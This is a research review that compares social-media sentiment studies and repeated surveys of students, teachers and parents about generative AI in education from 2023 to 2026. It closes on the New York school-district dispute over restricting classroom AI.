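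Many researchers moved from Twitter to Reddit. CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) describes a survey of 167 researchers that found over 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Reddit was by far the most popular replacement. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, found that the number of Twitter studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023 and then fell by 13%. They think much of the 2024 research used tweets from before the API change, so a recent publication date is a poor guide to when people wrote the tweets.

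Some later data exist. Khan and Celik's collection runs to December 2023, and *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) includes posts from September 2024. That month had 46,087 posts about generative AI and libraries, about 20 times the usual monthly number. Frequent words included "copyrighted", "plagiarize" and "politicians", which suggests a dispute over copyright. An average over the whole collection would largely reflect how people felt about that dispute. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that both researchers and users have started to leave Twitter, so even a large sample from 2026 would not show what the Twitter users of 2022 think now.

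Reddit also restricted free access to its API, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), but independent archives preserve its posts. One of these, Arctic Shift, allowed Yüce and colleagues to go back to November 2022.

Most of the later evidence comes from Reddit, so readers can easily mistake a difference between the platforms for a change over time. The loss of Twitter data doesn't in itself make later opinion look more negative.

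### Testing classifiers on education posts

In *Unpacking Generative AI in Education*, DeVito, Vallala and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of sentiment tools on this subject. They used 15 search phrases to collect Reddit posts over six months in 2024, then read every post to remove irrelevant ones. This left 1,199 posts and 13,959 direct replies to them. The most common sources were r/ChatGPT, r/Professors and r/Teachers.

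Two of the researchers labelled the sentiment of all the posts and of 2,443 randomly chosen comments. They worked together and settled disagreements by discussion, so the study doesn't show how often two independent readers would have agreed. The team then compared these labels with those from several programs. The results for comments were:

| Program | Correct labels | F1 score for neutral comments |
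|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without examples | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, without examples | 74.2% | 35.6% |
| VADER | 60.2% | 40.6% |
| TextBlob | 42.2% | 40.7% |

The first four are OpenAI language models that followed a written instruction, in one case with a few labelled examples. TextBlob is a word-list tool like VADER. The F1 score is high only if a program finds most of the neutral comments and rarely labels other comments neutral.

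VADER's 60.2% is a poor result for a tool that several of the Twitter studies relied on, though the comparison was not entirely fair. The GPT models were given the post that each comment answered, while VADER and TextBlob were given only the comment. Nobody could reliably rate a reply such as "Same here, twice this term" without knowing what had happened. The classifier that Yüce and colleagues used also lacked this context, since it scored each comment separately.

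The GPT models often mislabelled advice. For example, a student writes that a teacher has accused them of using ChatGPT and asks what to do. Someone recommends writing in Google Drive, because it saves earlier versions of a document, and adds that they are thankful they wrote their own essays that way. All the GPT models tended to label such replies as positive, but DeVito and colleagues labelled them neutral because the writer helps the student without giving an opinion of generative AI.

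The mistake is understandable because the reply is kind, offers a solution and contains the word "thankfully". The instruction also didn't specify that "sentiment" meant sentiment toward AI, so the model rated tone while the researchers rated something closer to stance. Adding examples of correctly labelled advice made the task clearer and helped raise GPT-4o's accuracy by six points, or about 150 comments.

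If the classifier that Yüce and colleagues used makes the same mistake, it counts some sympathy for accused students as positive sentiment. That would make Reddit look less negative than it is and narrow the gap with Twitter. But DeVito and colleagues didn't test that classifier. Koonchanok and colleagues tested it on tweets, where it found more positive and fewer negative posts than human readers or XLM-T, the program they chose, did. Those results may not hold on Reddit, and Yüce and colleagues warn that the classifier may misread the site's conventions because it learned from tweets.

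### Where the neutral posts went

How researchers count neutral posts has a clearer effect. Teerakapibal and Kusawat used a model closely related, and possibly identical, to the one Yüce and colleagues used. It rated 44.4% of education tweets as neutral, while the Reddit percentages leave only 6.8% for neutral, probably because of the cut-offs. This widens the gap with Twitter.

One way to reduce this problem is to leave out neutral posts and calculate what share of the rest is negative:

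| Study | Sample | Negative share of all posts | Negative share without neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teerakapibal and Kusawat | Education tweets with the hashtag, 2022–23 | 13.4% | 24% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | All ChatGPT tweets with the hashtag, 2022–23 | 18.9% | 35% |
| Li and colleagues | Education tweets, 2022–23 | 20.0% | 41% |
| DeVito and colleagues | Education posts and comments on Reddit, mainly 2024 | 46.9% | 55% |
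| Yüce and colleagues | Education forums on Reddit, 2022–26 | 64.2% | 69% |

By this measure, the gap between Koonchanok et al. and Yüce et al. falls from 45 points to 34. The gap between Li et al. and DeVito et al., who both studied education, is only 14 points. This adjustment is rough, because a program that avoids the neutral label may not divide doubtful posts evenly between positive and negative.

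Posts that contain both praise and criticism add to the uncertainty. *Exploring User Perspectives on ChatGPT* (2023) counted such posts separately. Among early users in education on several platforms, 30.6% expressed only positive views, 17.2% only negative views and 37.3% both, while 14.9% were neutral. A program with no mixed category would have to give that 37.3% another label, so the negative share of the same posts could range from 17.2% to 54.5%.

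### How far the search terms shaped the result

DeVito and colleagues searched for phrases such as "AI and personalized learning", "AI tutors in schools" and "Future of education with AI". Most of the phrases sound like the language of educational technology professionals, and only one, "Generative AI and academic integrity", was directly about cheating. The sample is therefore probably more optimistic than one from a search for complaints.

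There was optimism about personalised learning, the second-largest topic, with 18% of posts. Teachers wrote 291 positive and 187 negative posts and comments on it, and students wrote 64 positive and 44 negative ones. Teachers described using AI to answer students' harder questions, and many people valued having a tutor at home. Posts about learning languages were also generally favourable.

The largest topic was ethics and integrity, which accounted for 30.6% of posts and 51.0% of comments. Students wrote 1,073 negative and 569 positive posts and comments about it. Across the whole collection, 46.9% of posts and comments were negative, 37.7% were positive and 15.4% were neutral.

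The 15 phrases probably shaped the Reddit sample less than their wording suggests. They found many stories of cheating, even though a student who writes "I've been accused of using ChatGPT" has used none of them. Reddit's search probably returned posts that contained only some of the words in a phrase.

Excluding neutral posts and comments, 41% of what students wrote about personalised learning was negative, compared with 65% of what they wrote about ethics and integrity. If one search found only material about learning and another only material about integrity, their results would differ by about 25 points. That is a rough upper limit on the effect of subject, and the gap between Twitter and Reddit on the same measure is 34 points, so subject would not explain all of it.

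The real samples differ much less. Ethics and integrity makes up 49% of the posts and comments that DeVito and colleagues collected, and academic integrity makes up 37.1% of those that Yüce and colleagues collected. The two teams defined their topics differently, but a greater focus on cheating can't easily explain why Yüce and colleagues found more negativity. The choice of forums may matter more, because DeVito and colleagues drew heavily on r/ChatGPT and r/ArtificialIntelligence, where many members presumably like the technology, while Yüce and colleagues used only education forums.

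Gaba and De Cristofaro searched for phrases such as "AI cheating" and "AI detector" and found negative emotion in 66.3% of high-school posts. That is 19 percentage points above the negative share in DeVito and colleagues' sample, although both studies used Reddit posts from nearly the same period. The search terms are only one possible cause, since most of the high-school posts came from teachers and GPT-4 was labelling emotions. Whatever the cause, the gap between these two Reddit studies is almost half as large as the gap between the Twitter and Reddit results.

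Yüce and colleagues also searched for the names of AI detectors, including Turnitin and GPTZero, which would make their result more negative. However, 65.1% of the records they found matched only the word "AI", so the detectors' names can't have brought in more than about a third of the records, and that third also includes every post that named ChatGPT.

The Twitter searches had the opposite bias. A student's complaint that a professor had called an essay "AI" would appear in Koonchanok and colleagues' data only if it included #ChatGPT, and few people would add a product's hashtag to a personal complaint.

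### Short public posts and long threads

An ordinary tweet has room for about 50 words and is written for anyone who happens to see it. People use tweets to share a link, make a joke or promote an event. In Reddit's education forums, mostly teachers talk with other teachers and students ask for advice. Members know roughly who will read their posts, and they often come because something has gone wrong.

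The results also depend on whether replies are counted. DeVito and colleagues found 108 posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of using AI. These made up 9% of the posts but received 4,893 comments, 35% of the total. They averaged 45 comments each, compared with eight for the other posts. Four of the five posts with the most upvotes were also from this group.

Suppose a student complains on both platforms. The tweet counts once, and only if it includes the hashtag. Replies count only if they repeat it. On Reddit, the post and all 45 of its comments can enter the data.

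Not all of those replies are negative, and many are the kind of practical advice that the GPT models had trouble classifying. Only 45.2% of comments had the same sentiment as the post they answered, which DeVito and colleagues take as a sign of lively discussion rather than an echo chamber. About 39% would match by chance if posts and comments both had the sentiment shares of the whole collection, so a comment's tone seems to depend only weakly on the post's.

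Students can also behave differently on other platforms. Li and colleagues describe research on TikTok videos from 2023 that promoted ChatGPT for assignments and discussed ways to get past AI detectors. A student who has evaded a detector has good reason to make a cheerful video about it, while one who has been wrongly flagged needs advice.

Reddit is not inherently negative, though. *ChatGPT, a Friend or Foe for Education?* (2023) found more positive than negative language in early Reddit posts, and posts that called ChatGPT useful received more engagement than those that did not. But only 38 posts called it useful, far too few to show early optimism on Reddit when compared with a quarter of a million records.

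### Anger at detectors, at cheating and at AI

An angry post in an education forum may be aimed at an AI detector, at students who cheat or at AI itself. All three count as negative, but only the last clearly shows opposition to AI.

Anger at detectors and at cheating is common. Besides the 108 posts about false accusations, about 90% of which were negative, DeVito and colleagues found 118 mostly negative posts by teachers who believed they had caught students cheating. Another 33 came from students who had been caught cheating, and 46 were about cheating that nobody had noticed. Together, these four groups made up a quarter of all posts and received almost half of the comments.

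One post with more than 8,000 upvotes started an argument about teachers who use AI for grading but don't let students use it. A student who calls that hypocritical may like AI and want more of it in the classroom, or may want less. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) points out that a text can take a stance on something it never names, which makes such cases hard for software to classify.

Better sentiment tools would not solve this problem. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well one could predict stance from human sentiment labels, which no program could be expected to beat. The labels helped but were not sufficient.

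Treating tone as stance probably distorts the Reddit results more than the Twitter ones. Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured stance toward ChatGPT in tweets from the first two months, and 38% of the tweets that took a side were unfavourable. Koonchanok and colleagues measured tone, and 35% of the tweets with a positive or negative tone were negative. The samples differ, but tone and stance seem to give a similar overall balance when people are mostly talking about ChatGPT itself. In education forums, people talk much more about detectors, grades and punishments, so tone is a weaker guide to stance. If many of the angry posts there are not against AI, the platforms differ less in attitude than in tone.

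### One method over several years

A study that applied the same method to education posts on both platforms would avoid many of these problems. In *Exploring User Perception and Attitudes towards ChatGPT Using Sentiment Analysis*, Hussain and Andleeb (2024) ran several tools on education posts from Twitter and Reddit. One tool rated 30% of the posts as positive, 59% as neutral and 11% as negative. But they report results only for the two platforms combined, so their results can't be used to compare Twitter with Reddit.

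*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the best long record from a single platform, but it is not about education. It covers Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 forums about AI companies and their products. A language model rated each post's sentiment toward the AI model or company it mentioned, which is closer to stance than to tone. The ratings agreed well with the majority view of three human readers on a sample of 150 posts (weighted F1 of 0.82).

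Negative posts rose from 27% of posts about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Most of this increase was matched by a fall in neutral posts, from about 45% to 33%. Posts about Google's models also became more negative. These changes are the best evidence for the shock claim, because neither the platform nor the method changed.

Posts about Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, moved in the opposite direction. Their negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, and their positive share rose from about 20% to 35%, so people were not just growing tired of generative AI. Rahimzadeh and colleagues connect many of the changes to particular products, such as the backlash when OpenAI replaced a popular model with GPT-5 and the recovery after GPT-5.1. Annoyance with OpenAI over the loss of an old model is hardly a sign that early enthusiasm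 for AI has worn off. The people who post in these forums have probably also changed since 2022.

The platform can also matter. Negative posts about OpenAI increased on Reddit over the 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, while negative tweets about ChatGPT became rarer in spring 2023. The periods overlap by only three months, so this is not a proper test, but it is a reason not to treat results from one platform as a continuation of results from the other.

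By contrast, another Reddit study, by Naing and Udomwong (2024), found that negative perceptions of ChatGPT had declined slightly a year after its launch, according to DeVito and colleagues. Much of the Reddit discussion of AI is also about how well it works. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, which covers 230,576 posts from 39 forums between 2022 and 2025, found that technical performance and usability were the main dimensions of trust and distrust. Such judgements may be weak evidence of whether people want AI in schools.

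### Which claims survive

Comparisons within a single study are the safest because they use the same platform, search terms and classifier, so a constant bias largely cancels out. Examples include the decline in negative tweets under #ChatGPT in the first half of 2023, the growing share of Reddit discussion about enforcing misconduct rules, and the rise in negative posts about OpenAI. The OpenAI finding, however, concerns users of AI products, not schools.

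The evidence for a difference in sentiment between topics is even stronger. DeVito et al. and Yüce et al. used different search terms, forums and classifiers, but both found that people write much more negatively about accusations and cheating than about using AI to learn or to get work done. A flaw in one of the methods is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in both studies.

The claims that early opinion was unusually positive and that people in education became more negative between 2023 and 2026 both depend on comparing studies. Most of the known biases exaggerate the difference between the results. Hashtags attract promotional tweets, XLM-T misses some negative tweets, Reddit's long threads give extra weight to disputes, and the Reddit cut-offs leave hardly any neutral posts. Misreading advice as positive would reduce the difference, but is unlikely to outweigh the other biases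 combined. Opinion may really have worsened, but probably by much less than 45 points.

Using Yüce and colleagues' data to calculate sentiment in the education forums for the first half of 2023 would help settle the question. If about 64% of those early posts and comments were already negative, differences in platform and method would explain nearly all of the gap. If the share was much lower, that would be the first direct evidence from education forums for the shock claim, although researchers would still need to check whether the same people had been posting throughout.

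## Students and staff in repeated surveys, 2023 to 2026

Sentiment scores from social media depend on who chooses to post. Repeating the same survey question with a similar sample each year avoids much of that problem, because each student counts equally, however strongly they feel.

Surveys have weaknesses too. Some people decline to answer, pollsters change the wording, and two random samples differ by chance. If a percentage moves from p₁ to p₂ between samples of n₁ and n₂ people, chance alone is an unlikely explanation only when the change is larger than about

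1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 1,050 people in each sample and answers near 50%, that is about 4.3 percentage points. Weighting the answers usually raises it slightly.

Survey questions about AI measure at least four things: use, approval, worry and the expected effect on learning. A student might use AI for every essay, think universities should restrict it, worry mostly about being falsely accused of cheating, and expect to learn less. A rise in one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a change in the others.

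The main survey series begin in 2024 or 2025, too late to show whether the first months after ChatGPT's release were unusual. Several of the attitudes they track had not settled by then.

### Four groups at Ulster University

Each February from 2024 to 2026, researchers surveyed undergraduates, doctoral researchers, teaching staff and non-teaching staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland. They published the results in July 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale. All four groups received sixteen statements, some in adapted wording, and only students received another five.

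The team used a mixed-effects regression, which allows for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others to everything. It then compared each group's average ratings between years. These are the main changes from 2024 to 2026, in points on the scale:

| Statement | Students | Doctoral researchers | Teaching staff | Non-teaching staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have experience using ChatGPT or similar tools | +0.39 | +0.58 | +0.75 | +0.87 |
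| AI is part of my instruction, research or job | +0.59 | +0.49 | +0.82 | +0.86 |
| I have had training or instructions on AI | +0.76 | +1.39 | +0.88 | +0.44 |
| AI text tools could benefit students | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| I trust AI to mark assignments | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Students should be restricted from using AI for coursework | +0.25 | −0.50 | No clear change | No clear change |
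| AI has value in education | −0.26 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The −0.26 in the last row corrects a probable misprint in the published table.

Students' experience with AI rose by 0.31 points in the first year and showed no clear change in the second. Their plans to use AI for coursework followed the same pattern. Most of the clear changes among staff came in the second year, when they were apparently still catching up with students. By 2026, teaching staff reported more experience with the tools than students did.

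Distrust of AI marking came closest to being a settled attitude in the survey. Almost half of respondents strongly disagreed that they trusted it, most of the others disagreed, and around a tenth agreed. This held in all three years, although many respondents' use of the tools grew considerably.

Students became less favourable toward AI in education between 2025 and 2026. Their average agreement that it has value in education fell by 0.28 points, and their average agreement that people use it there "for good and helpful reasons" fell by 0.26. Fewer students chose "agree" and more chose "strongly disagree". A minority of students could have caused declines of this size, because the average would fall by 0.27 points if 9% switched from "agree" to "strongly disagree" and nobody else changed their answer.

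Students also continued to agree that AI text tools could benefit them. The word "could" may matter, because a student can believe that AI would make a good tutor and still be unimpressed by its effect on their course.

The survey involved about 200 comparisons between years, so up to ten could look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold if the team made no correction. The two declines are also less independent than they seem, since a student who is annoyed with AI will probably rate both statements lower. But the British and American surveys below found a similar cooling, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

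### Errors in the Ulster results

The paper has several inconsistencies, and one of them affects a main conclusion. It gives the total sample as 1,665, but the numbers in its table of participants add up to 2,023. If 1,665 is the number of people and 2,023 the number of completed questionnaires, some people took part more than once, and their answers could show whether individuals changed their minds. The regression includes a term for each person, but this doesn't show whether anyone took part more than once, because the term would be needed anyway when each person rated many statements.

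The plus and minus signs in the results table are a bigger problem. A change over two years should equal the sum of the two yearly changes, and it does in the rows that give all three figures. For example, students' reports that their instructors had discussed AI rose by 0.42 in the first year and 0.36 in the second, which matches the two-year change of 0.78.

For AI's value in education, however, the table shows a rise of 0.26 over two years and a fall of 0.28 in the second. Ratings would have had to rise by 0.54 in the first year, but the table shows no significant change for that year. If the two-year figure is −0.26, the first-year change is only +0.02, which is consistent with that result. The text also describes a decline, so the table almost certainly omits a minus sign. The rows on good and helpful reasons and on students' openness to further instruction in AI seem to have the same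 error.

The change in students' support for restricting student use of AI is harder to determine, because the results section says it rose and the discussion says it fell. The table gives +0.25 over two years and +0.26 in the second year. In the three faulty rows, only the two-year figure has the wrong sign. The same error is unlikely here, because it would mean that support fell by 0.51 in the first year, a change that would surely have appeared in the table.

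Student support for restriction probably rose. The paper's discussion section may have confused the students with the doctoral researchers, whose support fell by half a point. Every group's average was close to neutral, but people chose answers across the whole scale, so the averages do not reflect indifference.

The survey better supports the conclusion that students and staff moved closer together, at least on restrictions and experience, than the paper's conclusion that the gap widened. The paper attributes the widening partly to students wanting fewer restrictions and teaching staff wanting more. But the table shows no significant change among teaching staff in any year, and students probably moved toward wanting more restrictions. Teaching staff also overtook students in experience.

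### British undergraduates: more use, less approval

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has surveyed undergraduates about generative AI three times. Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and study tools, sponsors the series. The latest edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), covers 1,054 full-time students polled in December 2025.

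In HEPI's surveys, the share of students using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in the 2024 edition to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share using it for assessed work rose from 53% to 88%, and by 2026 it was 94%. HEPI changed its pollster between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so some of the increase between them may come from a different sample. Growth since 2025 could only be small because so few non-users were left.

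The survey also asks which uses students consider acceptable in assessed work. Comparing those answers with what students do gives a less comfortable picture:

| Use of AI in assessed work | Have done it: 2024, 2025, 2026 | Consider it acceptable: 2024, 2025, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 36%, 58%, 61% | 66%, 63%, 58% |
| Summarising an article | 24%, 47%, 49% | 53%, 57%, 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 25%, 40%, 40% | 54%, 50%, 46% |
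| Structuring thoughts | not asked, 39%, 39% | not asked, 50%, 43% |
| Including AI text directly | 3%, 8%, 12% | 3%, 6%, 15% |

In 2024, almost twice as many students approved of asking AI to explain a concept as had done it. By 2026, slightly more had done it than approved. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students formed a view of the tools first and started using them later. That explains the change from 2024 to 2025 well, because use rose sharply.

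It explains the change from 2025 to 2026 less well. For the first four uses in the table, the gaps between approval and use shrank by a combined 28 percentage points, of which 23 came from falling approval and only five from rising use.

The fall in approval is unlikely to be due entirely to the two options HEPI added to the list in 2026. They may have drawn responses away from the existing options, but HEPI also added them to the question about use, where the figures held steady or rose.

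Student approval of including AI-generated text directly in an assignment, the use closest to ordinary cheating, more than doubled in a year, to 15%, while support for milder uses fell. Student opinion on acceptable use seems to have become less clear-cut. Some universities now set assignments that require AI, which could change what students given those assignments consider acceptable.

### What British students worry about

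Most worries about using AI declined even as approval fell. The share of students who said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% to 42%. The share citing false results fell from 51% to 35%, and the share citing institutional bans or discouragement fell from 31% to 21%. Environmental impact was the only reason that became much more common, rising from 15% to 23%.

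Fear of accusation was still the most common deterrent. One student avoided certain words in essays in case a detector flagged them, and another worried constantly despite never having used AI for an assignment. These comments closely resemble the accusation stories on Reddit, but the survey percentages also show how common the fear was, which Reddit posts can't. It was widespread, though it deterred fewer students than a year earlier.

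Students who cited learning as a reason to use or avoid AI were about evenly split, and this barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 20% said they were more likely to use AI because they learned more with it, and 18% said they were less likely to use it because they learned more without it. In 2026, the figures were 19% and 20%. Most students chose neither reason, perhaps because they had more practical ones. The share who cited saving time as a reason to use AI also fell, from 51% to 45%, and Stephenson and Armstrong wonder whether familiarity has made students more sceptical of the benefits.

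Students were also asked, for the first time, how AI had affected the student experience overall. Of those surveyed, 49% said AI had improved it, 16% said AI had made it worse, and 35% said it had made no significant difference. Students therefore had a fairly good opinion of the tools, despite disapproving of particular uses. Without earlier figures, it is unclear whether the 49% is rising or falling.

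### Young Americans lose enthusiasm

The sharpest fall in positive feeling comes from the polling company Gallup, which surveys Americans aged 14 to 29. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025) supplies the baseline, and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) repeats many of the questions with more than 1,500 people:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly | 47% | 51% |
| AI makes me excited | 36% | 22% |
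| AI makes me hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| AI makes me angry | 22% | 31% |
| AI makes me anxious | 41% | 42% |
| AI can help me work faster | 66% | 56% |
| AI can help me learn faster | 53% | 46% |

Excitement fell by more than a third, while anxiety did not change. Use changed slightly, but Gallup treats the difference as no change.

A change in the mix of users can't explain much of this. Among daily users, 44% are excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never use it, so a fall in daily use would have lowered the average. But frequency of use stayed about the same, and excitement fell by 18 points among daily users. The group of daily users will have changed somewhat in a year, though hardly enough to cause a drop of that size.

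These questions concern AI in general, and young people have reasons to dislike it that are unrelated to school. Among those with jobs, the share who thought its risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%. Education Week (2026) points out that Gallup didn't publish the emotion figures separately for school students, so the averages combine 15-year-olds in school with 27-year-olds worried about starting a career.

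The fall was seven points on the question about learning speed, which is closer to education. But the share who expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information was 42% in 2026, not significantly different from the year before. Eight in ten also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. People can hold both opinions, since a tool that helps them finish homework faster may also leave them unable to do it alone.

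### More homework with AI, and more concern about thinking

RAND, an American research organisation, found that use of AI and worry about it rose together. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) drew on RAND's American Youth Panel. The December 2025 survey had 1,214 respondents, from middle school to college age (MeriTalk, 2026).

The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. K-12 Dive reports that it grew from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools. College students' use was steady, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). This fits the Ulster and HEPI results, where university students' use had mostly levelled off by 2025.

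From February to December, the share of students who thought using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%. Among high school students it rose from 55% to 65%, Education Week reports, and 70% of college students shared the concern by December.

The growth in use should, if anything, have reduced this figure. In December 60% of students who used AI thought it harmed critical thinking, compared with 78% of those who did not, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. If each group had held these views all along, the rise in use from 48% to 62% would have changed the average as follows:

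before: 0.48 × 60% + 0.52 × 78% ≈ 69%

after: 0.62 × 60% + 0.38 × 78% ≈ 67%

The change in the shares of users and non-users would, by itself, have lowered concern by about 2.5 points. Concern instead rose by 13 points, so it must have grown considerably among users, non-users or both.

A 2026 University of Virginia blog post summed up the findings in its title, *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway*, but this describes fewer students than the two headline figures suggest. If 62% of students use AI for homework and 60% of those users see harm in it, about 37% of all students use it despite seeing harm. Another 30% see harm and don't use it, and 25% use it without this concern.

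Schwartz told Education Week that believing AI harms your thinking "isn't proof" that it does. The survey measures students' expectations, which may overstate or understate the harm.

The series is also too short to show whether the level has settled. May and December fall at different points in the school year, and a 15-year-old may have much more written homework in December. Comparing December 2025 with December 2026 would remove this seasonal difference.

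Differences between pollsters are another reason to follow each series separately. Gallup reports that 74% of school students in 2026 said their school had rules on AI, up from 51% in 2025. In RAND's survey, only about one in three middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule, a term that probably excludes rules set by individual teachers. Plotting RAND's figure after Gallup's on one chart would make it look as if schools were abolishing their rules.

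### Why use something you disapprove of?

One explanation is that students feel they have little choice. In HEPI's survey, some who avoided AI complained that classmates who used it got better marks for less work. Yet only 14% of students said they used AI because others did, compared with 47% who wanted to improve the quality of their work. Students may, however, be reluctant to admit that others influenced them.

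Experience with AI may also explain the loss of enthusiasm. A student who has handed in a dozen assignments written with AI may notice that they remember little of them. One student told HEPI, "I'm not using my brain at all." The Gallup figures are consistent with this, since daily users lost a great deal of enthusiasm. But users are still more positive than non-users in both American surveys. That could be because using AI reassures people, or because people who distrust it never start.

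News about AI and jobs could have caused the same fall even if no one's experience of homework had changed. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to follow the same students over time and record when they started using AI. RAND's panel could in principle do that.

Excitement among young Americans and students' ratings at Ulster both fell between 2025 and 2026, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, so a brief burst of enthusiasm after the release does not explain these declines very well. There may have been an earlier decline, but these surveys started too late to record one.

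### Teachers in American schools

The two most similar surveys of American teachers suggest that their use of AI has stopped growing. Both come from Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, an American charity that funds education projects. *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Malek Ash) reported that 60% had used an AI tool for their work in the 2024–25 school year. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, October 2026) put the figure for 2025–26 at 59%.

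The two surveys aren't a true series, however. The first covered 2,232 public-school teachers from RAND's teacher panel, who answered in spring 2025. The second covered 1,952 educators from Gallup's own panel, who answered between 28 July and 14 August 2026 (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). These educators were recalling the previous school year during their summer holidays. The first survey also asked about nine specific tasks, which may have reminded teachers of occasions they would otherwise have forgotten.

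Such differences can matter a great deal. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, in which 85% of teachers had used AI in 2024–25. Gallup's figure for the same year was 60%. Since surveys can differ this much, the agreement between 60% and 59% could be a coincidence, and use could have risen or fallen by several points.

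A third Gallup publication, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman), reports that only 18% of teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 had received formal guidance on AI from school administrators. It also mentions that six in ten teachers use AI, but that figure comes from earlier research, so it does not add a new measurement of AI use between the other two surveys.

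In the October results, most teachers who used AI as an office assistant felt that it left them with more time for the work they valued most, with 13% reporting much more and 51% somewhat more. Another 29% noticed no effect, and 7% said they lost time. Use was highest among educators in their forties, at 67%, and lowest among those aged 60 and over, at 46%.

Gallup's 2025 survey found that most users saved time on each of the nine tasks. Time saved is not the same measure as time for students, because a teacher who finishes a worksheet sooner may spend the time on another worksheet. Still, the finding suggests that teachers were reasonably satisfied with AI for their own work in both years.

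In the 2025 survey, 28% of teachers opposed AI tools in the classroom, according to The 74's *Survey*. By June 2026, a majority worried that AI was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves, according to an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a teacher can worry about students' thinking and still favour some classroom use. In late November, *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026) also found educators divided over AI's role.

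### British teachers

The share of UK teachers who regularly use AI doubled in a year to about 80%, according to a YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers published in August 2026 and described in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026). Of those who used it, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked as long as before. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that one in ten said AI had increased their workload.

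The same month, Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) reported "rapidly fading enthusiasm" among UK teachers, probably from the same poll. If the description is accurate, British teachers, like British students, were using AI more but had a less favourable opinion of it. Part of the fall could be a composition effect, because when use doubles in a year, many of the new users had held out until then and may have started because their school told them to. Figures for teachers who had already used AI in 2025 would show whether their enthusiasm fell too.

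### Are students and staff converging?

The gap in AI use between students and teachers has narrowed at Ulster, where teaching staff started behind students and overtook them, and probably in British schools. American teachers' use seems to have stayed flat while their pupils' use of AI for homework grew. Those pupils may have caught up with their teachers, since the RAND and Gallup figures for late 2025 and 2026 are both near 60%. But the similarity is weak evidence, because one figure counts students who use AI for homework and the other counts teachers who used any AI tool for work during a whole year.

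Concern about learning is now common in both groups. Two-thirds of American students think AI harms critical thinking, and a majority of teachers fear that it makes independent thought harder to learn. Students clearly became more concerned during 2025. Teachers were asked the question with that wording in only one poll, so they may have been worried before students were, or may have grown more worried at the same time.

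Only the Ulster survey included comparable statements for students and staff in the same years. The two groups agreed most clearly about marking. Students don't want AI to grade their assignments, and lecturers don't want to have AI do their marking. Neither view changed over two years of growing experience with AI. Students' opinion of AI's value in education fell, but staff weren't asked about this, so the survey can't show whether lecturers' opinion fell too.

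## Parents, voters and the dispute over AI in schools in 2026

During 2025–26, the fourth school year with ChatGPT, parents in New York City and Los Angeles campaigned against AI in classrooms. On 2 September 2026, the two cities' school districts, the largest in the United States, both announced that they were restricting students' use of it. These new restrictions alone don't show that public opinion had shifted, because a small, well-organised group can change a policy while most people think much as they did before.

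### New York: from guidance to a moratorium

In March 2026, New York's school system published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that almost all student use fell in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, teachers and students formed the previous autumn, wanted no AI in classrooms for two years.

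In April, protesters took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall. The petition cited risks to privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment, according to ArcaMax. In June, most members of the City Council asked for a pause, according to News Times' *Majority of New York City Council Members Urge Mayor Mamdani to Pause* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city was "considering all of the options", News12 New York reported. The head of the school system, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark".

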